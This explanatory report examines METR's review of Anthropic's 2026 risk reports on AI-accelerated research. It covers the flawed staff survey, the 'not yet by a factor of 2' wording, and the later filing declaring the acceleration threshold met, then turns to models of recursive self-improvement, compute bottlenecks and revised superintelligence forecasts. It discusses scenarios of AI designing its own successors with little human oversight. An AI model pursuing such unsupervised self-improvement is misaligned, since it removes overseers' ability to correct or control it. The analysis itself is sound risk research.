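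The rule on outside review has a more immediate effect. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer then comments publicly on the reasoning and whether the redactions were justified, but may not disclose confidential details.

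### The February report and its staff survey

Anthropic's first risk report under the rewritten policy, in February 2026, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out much. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

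METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* critiques that survey in detail. The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the entry-level job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the results would have looked reassuring despite a serious risk.

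Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Following up only with people who gave high answers can only lower the results. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

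One of the five participants never answered the question directly. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR criticised it for counting a missing answer as a "no". The survey's wording also encouraged low answers, as in a table of questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR accepted the conclusion about risk based on other evidence. It said AI could speed up research dramatically before fully automating it, for example by carrying out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction. Six months later, some of Anthropic's researchers were describing work close to this.

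METR suggested offering survey respondents an answer such as "<1%", surveying more people and wording the questions neutrally. It also wanted Anthropic to report leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and research spending, which change before the benchmark scores of finished models do.

### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, addressed the pace of AI development and covered models as of 15 July. These included an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating than in February, with the company's best task-based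 tests now saturated.

The public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the baseline was how fast the work would go without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" into July. METR gave a very similar account of the causes in November.

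METR read a private version in which Anthropic was more hesitant. Brinsa reports that the central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

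The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is optimistic given how widely METR's own estimates ranged. With a central estimate of 1.97, the true figure has a 46% chance of being above 2. If Anthropic was right that the number was probably too high, and the best estimate was 1.85, the chance is still 31%. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore more likely true than false, but the odds were not far from even.

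### The "early warning threshold"

METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold". Anthropic's current policy has no threshold with that name. Zinner takes the phrase to mean the acceleration threshold, which seems the more likely reading. When Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in 2024, it described the threshold as a possible early warning sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The current policy mentions earlier, less demanding thresholds only as something that it might be sensible to add.

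If METR did mean a lower threshold, its finding is weaker evidence about the threshold in Anthropic's policy, because models can reach a lower threshold well before the pace of progress doubles.

"Plausible" is also weaker than "probable". According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR therefore disagreed with Anthropic less about whether the company had crossed the threshold than about how clearly it had told the public that it was close.

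### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic next addressed the subject in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale. It warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared this filing with the two later versions. In the 2 November version, Anthropic added that it had already failed to notice such an acceleration in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

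In the 2 November version, Anthropic wrote that it had not judged any current model to exceed the threshold, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article for the Chinese site DoNews. Anthropic also wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

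METR's assessment came out three days later, and the day after that Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She pointed to the roughly doubled pace and to METR's view that AI was now the main reason for it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, which fits the third condition.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the strict wording leaves room to disagree. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's definition refers to overall capabilities, and tests suggest that models are much weaker at research judgment. Cotra also compares the recent pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR's central figures give a factor of 1.7 when the comparison is with a world without AI. Her argument is stronger for the word "expects", because a company near a doubling, with better models on the way and no bottleneck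 in sight, has good reason to expect one.

Anthropic used that part of the definition four days later. In its second amendment, on 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the sentence saying it had not judged any current model to exceed the threshold.

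The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be true, since the card assesses one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

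This difference could affect what Anthropic now has to do. The planned precautions apply at the threshold, but outside review is required when a risk report covers a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed it. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that outside review is not yet required. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is broader, because it also covers a model that the company will "imminently develop". Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Its next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and would be a natural place to explain which duties it accepts.

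Outsiders cannot yet check the expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Zinner, writing two days after the filing, also could not find a separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so readers who follow the company's safety reports but not its share sale could easily have missed the change.

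### Did Anthropic understate the speedup?

The case against Anthropic is mainly that its August report left out the caveat. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.2 and 1.97, but with a threshold of 2, those figures call for very different levels of concern. Anthropic knew its estimate was just below the threshold and thought the true figure might be above it. It promises in its own policy that its risk reports will be "direct, candid, and informative", and a rounded figure would have given competitors very little information.

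Anthropic made a similar error in the February report by counting a missing survey answer as reassurance. Both errors made the risk look lower, though two are too few to show intent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains of a related habit in the August report, where Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

The word "expect" adds to the criticism. It was already in the policy in August, so the threshold depended on whether Anthropic expected the factor to reach two, as well as on whether it already had. Anthropic's central estimate was then just below two and more capable models were on the way, so it could have declared the threshold met on the same kind of grounds it used in November.

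In Anthropic's defence, its public statement matched its best estimate. It thought the true figure was below two and that its calculation was more likely too high than too low. Most of the METR researchers involved also leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. If Anthropic had announced a doubling that it did not believe had happened, critics could have accused it of exaggerating its technology ahead of a share sale.

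Anthropic also gave METR the private wording, and nobody outside the company would otherwise have known of the difference. It was not required to do so in August, because it had not found that any model crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have demanded an outside review but had not. Three months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for conclusive benchmark results, which suggests it was not trying to hide how fast it was moving.

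The change between August and November may also reflect new evidence. There were four more months of progress between the July models and the November filing, and METR thought AI's share of the speedup was growing. An estimate of slightly under two in July and an expectation of more than two in November could both be honest.

Anthropic seems to have reported its central estimate fairly but conveyed its uncertainty poorly. The private statement that the figure could plausibly exceed two contained no trade secret, and publishing it would have changed how a careful reader understood the public statement. "About two, probably slightly less" would have been just as faithful to the company's own calculation and would have left METR much less to correct.

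## Theoretical models: what a doubled pace implies for research labour and an intelligence explosion

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. Some of the improvement comes from extra training compute rather than better methods, and finding better methods takes chips as well as researchers' time. Cotra accounts for both factors and concludes from METR's measurement that AI may have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, uses the same measurement to consider whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

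### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers, so on a logarithmic scale the growth of the two parts adds up:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth from better methods.

Suppose Anthropic's capability index used to rise 15 points a year, half from growth in training compute and half from better methods. At twice the pace, it rises 30. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, so compute still adds 7.5 points and methods have to add the other 22.5, three times as many as before. If methods used to add 10 of the 15 points, they now have to add 25, or 2.5 times as many. Cotra's estimate that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast is therefore consistent with methods having supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Cotra then widens the range to between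 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

To get from methods to researchers, she uses what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of improvement in methods ∝ labour^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a).

In Greenblatt's formula, each extra 1% of labour speeds up improvement by about 0.55%. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, so her figure is 0.5%. With Cotra's figure, doubling the labour makes methods improve only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers still share the same chips. The labour needed is the square of the speedup, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

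"Labour" here has the same strict meaning as Kwa's researcher uplift, a gain in speed at everything researchers do, including meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving staff a fourfold gain in this sense. Adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff by the same factor, because ten people get less than ten times as much done in an hour as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a fourfold gain in speed by hiring any number of people.

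Her last step accounts for discoveries getting harder to find. In the past, hiring and new chips added enough research effort each year to offset this. When methods improve faster, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, but hiring continues at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more of the labour just to maintain the new pace.

Suppose research effort used to have to double every year to keep progress steady. If methods improve twice as fast, effort has to grow fourfold a year. Doubling the pace takes twice the effort at the start, and after six months it takes another 1.4 times, beyond the growth that hiring and new chips provide. If labour and compute have equal exponents, the necessary labour uplift rises from 4 to 8 times over those six months. If methods improve three times as fast, it rises from 9 to 36 times.

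Cotra settles on about tenfold and calls the figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, but the last step of the estimate alone could change it by more than the difference between the two figures.

### How far the estimate can move

METR's 80% share lowers the requirement considerably. In the example with 15 extra points a year, AI accounts for 12 of them. Without AI, methods would have added 10.5 points instead of 22.5, so AI made them improve 2.1 times as fast, not 3 times. The following table gives the labour uplift that a doubled overall pace would then require, if methods used to supply half of progress and before any allowance for harder discoveries:

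| Exponent on labour | AI caused all of the speedup | AI caused 80% | AI caused half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 4.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.55 | 7.4 times | 4.0 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.7 | 4.8 times | 3.0 times | 1.8 times |

Uncertainty about the overall pace matters as much. With equal exponents and an 80% share, a total speedup of 1.3 requires an uplift of only 2, while a total speedup of 3 requires an uplift of 7.7. Lifland and colleagues are right that a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, but how much bigger depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

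*My picture of the present in AI* works through the same steps forwards, from engineering to overall AI progress. It estimates that engineering is 1.6 times as fast but overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and methods are only one source of progress.

The whole derivation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. This may be its weakest assumption, and Tadepalli doubts it. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, methods that improve 2.1 to 3 times as fast would need only 2.1 to 3 times as much labour, with no squaring. That is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone in the second quarter of 2026. An uplift of 4 to 10 seems reasonable if Anthropic's chips for experiments followed the old trend, and something nearer 2 or 3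 if they grew in step with labour.

### Automation sooner, or acceleration afterwards

METR's finding bears on two predictions that people often treat as one. The first is that AI will soon automate all of AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Either could be true without the other. AI might automate all AI research next year and progress might then continue at a fast but steady pace, or full automation might take twenty years and then lead to explosive progress.

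Davidson updates strongly towards automation coming soon. AI is already speeding up research more than he expected, so less remains to automate, and the models are also improving faster. He updates only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on a loop in which a higher capability score gives a company more research labour, the labour adds to its total research effort, and the effort produces a still higher score. For progress to accelerate without extra compute, each pass through the loop has to produce a larger gain than the last.

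Davidson revises his view most on how much extra labour a gain in capability produces. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of points in one year, and he would have expected much less extra labour from a gain of that size. This conclusion depends on the estimates of labour uplift. If the true figure is nearer 2 than 10, the link between capability and labour looks much weaker.

The link from labour to total effort depends on whether a shortage of compute cancels out the gain from faster researchers. On an extreme view, extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. In his first version of the argument, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace ruled out strong views of this kind that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it "counts against" the most extreme one, and called his update minor. The softer wording is better, because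 the pace could have doubled partly because experiment compute grew faster. Even if faster compute growth played no part, compute could still limit the pace later.

Davidson slightly revises his view of the last link, from effort to a higher score, because some of the recent progress came from research becoming easier. The same effort therefore produced more improvement than he had expected.

A person who doubts that AI caused the speedup should revise this last link more than someone who accepts it. Suppose methods are improving three times as fast. If AI tripled the research effort, each unit of effort yields as much as before, but if effort from all sources rose by only half, each unit must now yield twice as much. Research done by AI would also have that higher yield, so once AI could supply the effort, the loop would be stronger than people had thought. Someone who rejects METR's 80%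 therefore still has a reason to take an explosion more seriously.

In the later version, Davidson adds that if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly, that could explain the faster progress without a higher than expected research yield or AI contribution. A temporary rise in yield would also weaken the argument. Reinforcement learning may have opened up easy gains that researchers will soon exhaust, as nostalgebraist's explanation of the speedup might suggest. In that case, research was unusually productive for a year or two, which is weak evidence of how productive it will be when AI takes over the research. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

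### The condition for acceleration with compute held fixed

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies the last part of this argument. In its scenario, AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. Better software still lets the company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, but each new improvement takes more work to find. Progress accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed to find each improvement.

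In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two researchers three months and the third takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over 1, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. In reality, physical limits would end the acceleration, though perhaps only after enormous progress.

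Forethought summarises the balance in a quantity, r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. "Software" covers new abilities as well as efficiency. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

- If r is above 1, doublings get faster, and progress accelerates with no extra hardware.
- If r is exactly 1, they keep taking the same time.
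- If r is below 1, they get slower.

If the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, the next ones take about 19, 12 and 7.6 days with an r of 3, or 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with an r of 0.7. Even the slowing sequence would improve software about 30-fold in ten months, which Forethought compares to how fast the best AI systems were improving in 2025 from all causes, including chips. A company that automated its research would therefore see a period of rapid progress with or without an explosion. A separate Forethought analysis estimates that software progress would initially be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

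Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. For algorithms in general, efficiency grew by about 28% a year while the computing workforce grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), and its estimate for computer chess was 0.8. After allowing for gains that these measures miss, such as new capabilities, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4.

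Those estimates come from a period when researchers also got more and better chips every year. Forethought cut its range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Greenblatt's formula gives a very similar discount, with research effort growing 0.55 times as fast when only labour grows as when labour and compute grow together. That turns a range of 1 to 4 into 0.55 to 2.2. Both ranges extend well below and well above 1, so the historical data are not enough to tell whether progress would accelerate. Forethought judged an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to prevent it.

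Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set a condition that applies before full automation too. They hold human labour and compute fixed and consider what happens when a developer's methods become 1% more efficient. If the yearly improvement in methods then grows by more than 1%, progress speeds up. Better methods affect that improvement in two ways:

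(direct effect) + (effect of methods on capability) × (effect of capability on improvement) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. The direct effect is usually below 1, because easy discoveries run out. Suppose it is 0.5, the effect of methods on capability is 0.8, and the effect of capability on improvement is 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and progress fades unless people or chips are added. If AI becomes more useful in research and the effect of capability on improvement rises to 0.7, the total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06, and progress accelerates without added people or chips.

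Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition. Based on engineers' reports, they roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% a point. Anthropic's models have recently been gaining 29 points a year. Compounded over 29 points, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 12, and a 15% gain would multiply it by about 58. This comparison is loose because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal one on Epoch's, but even a tenfold uplift looks too small to meet the condition.

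A doubled pace is thus compatible with a feedback loop that still depends on new chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the gain per point had been rising, so the loop could later become self-sustaining. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

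Critics of the intelligence explosion argument most often object that experiments limit the pace of progress. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant AI labour would not bring an enormous speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for compute as one of the strongest objections, since progress might reach a point where only more compute could speed it up.

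The Cobb-Douglas function has no such point. Enough labour can produce any speedup, however few chips there are, which is hard to believe for a field that learns by experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function:

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily labour can replace compute. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. Below 1, there is a ceiling on what labour alone can achieve. With equal weights and experiment compute on its old path, the formula gives these results:

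| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible improvement in methods | Labour for a 2.1-fold speedup in methods | Labour for a 3-fold speedup in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 4.6 times | 9 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times the old pace | 7.5 times | 42 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times the old pace | Impossible | Impossible |

METR's central figures imply that AI made methods improve 2.1 times as fast. If experiment compute did not grow faster, an elasticity of 0.5 or lower, the extreme view that Davidson rejects, is very hard to defend. An elasticity of 0.67 is still consistent with these figures, but it would leave little room for further acceleration. Without faster growth in compute, methods could improve at most four times as fast as before, and overall progress could reach at most 2.5 times its old pace if methods used to supply half of it. Anthropic's overall progress may already be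 at twice its old pace. From outside, a company approaching that limit would look much the same as one about to pass it, although METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next year.

Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. It adds that AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear and learn more from each result. They could also work on prompts and the software around a model, which takes less compute. It also argues that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

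Cheaper experiments help less if researchers have to test ideas near full size. When better methods make a given ability cheaper, companies usually spend the saving on a larger or better model, so a convincing test of the next idea has to be larger too. The argument from cheaper experiments is therefore strongest for improvements that work the same way at every scale. How many do is an empirical question, but a winning method from Anthropic's own safety project did not transfer cleanly to its production models, which is a reason not to assume that most will.

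In practice the supply of chips will not stay fixed, and Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. If compute rose eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, research would speed up by a factor of 5.1, but AI alone would account for only a factor of 2. An explosion driven by software alone is a useful test case because it needs no new factories, but a real acceleration would probably draw on both better software and more compute.

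### Scale, training time and harder discoveries

Some methods may only work, or only be discoverable, with a certain amount of training compute. Each increase in scale would then make a new set of easy improvements available, and much of the historical progress that seems to come from researchers' ingenuity would depend on growing compute. If compute were fixed, the easy improvements would run out and r would be lower than past estimates suggest.

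METR's study can hardly test this objection, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout. The speedup may have depended on that steady growth, even though the growth did not cause it. Davidson gives this as one reason he updated only slightly on compute bottlenecks. Forethought suggests studying whether past advances such as the Transformer depended on rapidly growing hardware.

Long training runs could also slow an intelligence explosion. If every generation of AI has to train for months before it can help build the next, even brilliant researchers would spend much of their time waiting. Forethought replies that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Shorter runs become more attractive as progress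 speeds up, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Training time therefore seems more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one, though efficiency gains used for speed can't also be used to make models more capable.

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but r must still fall eventually, because no amount of research can improve software beyond what the hardware physically allows. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are merely the first species on Earth able to do science. If the limit is far away, r could stay above 1 for a long time. Forethought adds that an explosion is somewhat more likely if full automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to fall.

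Returns could also fall because AI is good at only some kinds of discovery. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the common observation that AI still takes only the low-hanging fruit, and compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that picks all the low apples in one week has a large harvest that week and a very small one the next, until somebody builds a taller robot. If Claude has been doing something similar, part of Anthropic's recent pace comes from working through a backlog of easy improvements that nobody had time for. Later models may be able to make harder improvements, so the outcome depends on whether new improvements come within reach faster than the models use them up.

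Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve quickly at optimising research benchmarks without getting much better at other economically valuable work. Progress at the company could then accelerate while its effect on the wider world lagged behind. They also describe a case in which AI gets better at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement that research requires, which would hold back the feedback loop itself. METR's evidence from well-specified tasks cannot rule out this second case.

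## Forecasts revised after the assessment

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's earliest, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Other forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report, but several people who had followed the evidence closely did not.

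### Coders, researchers and superintelligence

People often run four events together when they talk about these dates:

- An automated coder could do all of an AI company's programming. The company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher could also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best people. A company would prefer it to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.
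- Full automation of AI research happens when a company actually lets AI do the research without people. A company could have the ability for some time before using it this way.
- Superintelligence would far exceed the best people at virtually every mental task. A lesser milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, only has to match them.

The definitions of the AI systems come from the AI Futures Project. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also estimates how far apart the events could be. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three years.

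### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's forecast dates were already getting earlier before METR's report. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. (A median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland was very unsure, giving a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none before October 2070.

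In November, Lifland and his colleagues all gave median forecasts between May and November 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland therefore now expects this harder milestone at least two years before the date he gave in August for the easier one. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

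The group says METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In December 2025 the group had moved its forecast dates for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it had come to expect less speedup before then. METR found a large speedup before full automation, which removes much of the reason for the later dates.

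The comparison with *AI 2027* is less alarming than the new dates. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. By METR's figures, however, AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. Models can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still speed up research more than expected.

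The forecasters used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, although staff may exaggerate. The forecasters' full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulations that match METR's 1.7-fold speedup, partly because automation continues to add speed in those simulations. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026.

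Selecting simulations in this way assumes that METR's figure is correct. A more cautious forecaster would allow for error. Someone who had given such a large speedup a 4% chance, and who thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if the speedup is real than if it is not, should now give it about a 29% chance. The group warns that the public evidence is inadequate and that its post, which was written quickly, may contain modelling errors.

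### Cotra, Todd and Greenblatt

Cotra showed that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls the extrapolation naive, but considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks the report points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, including in *AI 2027*.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030. Shortly before METR's report, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had underestimated the pace of AI progress. After the report, he extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on research automation and concluded, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude would lead the company's research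 by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

Anthropic had said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Extending a trend in this share to 100% assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, and choosing research directions is likely to be among the last, so the trend could slow well before 100%.

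Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress many of these forecasters use, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central figures imply a factor of 1.7, but the low end of its range implies about 1.2, so his expectation could still turn out to be right. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave his estimate of a 6% chance that "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for weeks, would arrive by early 2027.

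Greenblatt's main reason was that the necessary progress was far faster than existing trends. At the time, METR's trend implied a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Its November estimate for the best public models was about a working week, more than twice as long. He had also argued that AI would greatly speed up progress only at a higher level of capability. If METR's central estimate is right, a substantial speedup came earlier than he expected.

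### Forecasters who moved little or not at all

Some people had predicted early dates well before METR's report. In May, Clark estimated in *Import AI 455* a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models less advanced than the best. He relied mainly on public evidence of rapid gains in coding and research tasks.

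Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It would surprise but not shock him if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He changed his forecast only slightly after METR's report because he had already revised it substantially, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. He thinks some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it is only a realistic possibility.

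Karthik Tadepalli moved in the other direction after publishing an explanation that largely supported METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence, because AI may still need data from other fields that take time to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

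Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as fast as the forecasts require. Under Greenblatt's formula, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

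OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3. This question is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them consider what they would give up. But GPT-5.2 is a capable model from 2025, so the answers leave out whatever researchers already gained from it. They also come from OpenAI, where AI may help less than at Anthropic.

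Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for Tadepalli's doubts. Its newest Gemini models have nearly caught up with its competitors' models, which would be surprising if better internal AI were now the main competitive advantage. Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people reacted much more strongly to METR's report than to evidence pointing the other way.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off an intelligence explosion within about three years without extra computing power. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

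Their disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI research is automated. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as needing enormous amounts of training data, to disappear quickly once automated research speeds up. Better benchmark scores can't easily settle this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Erdil and Lifland differ more on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI than on how fast the scores will rise.

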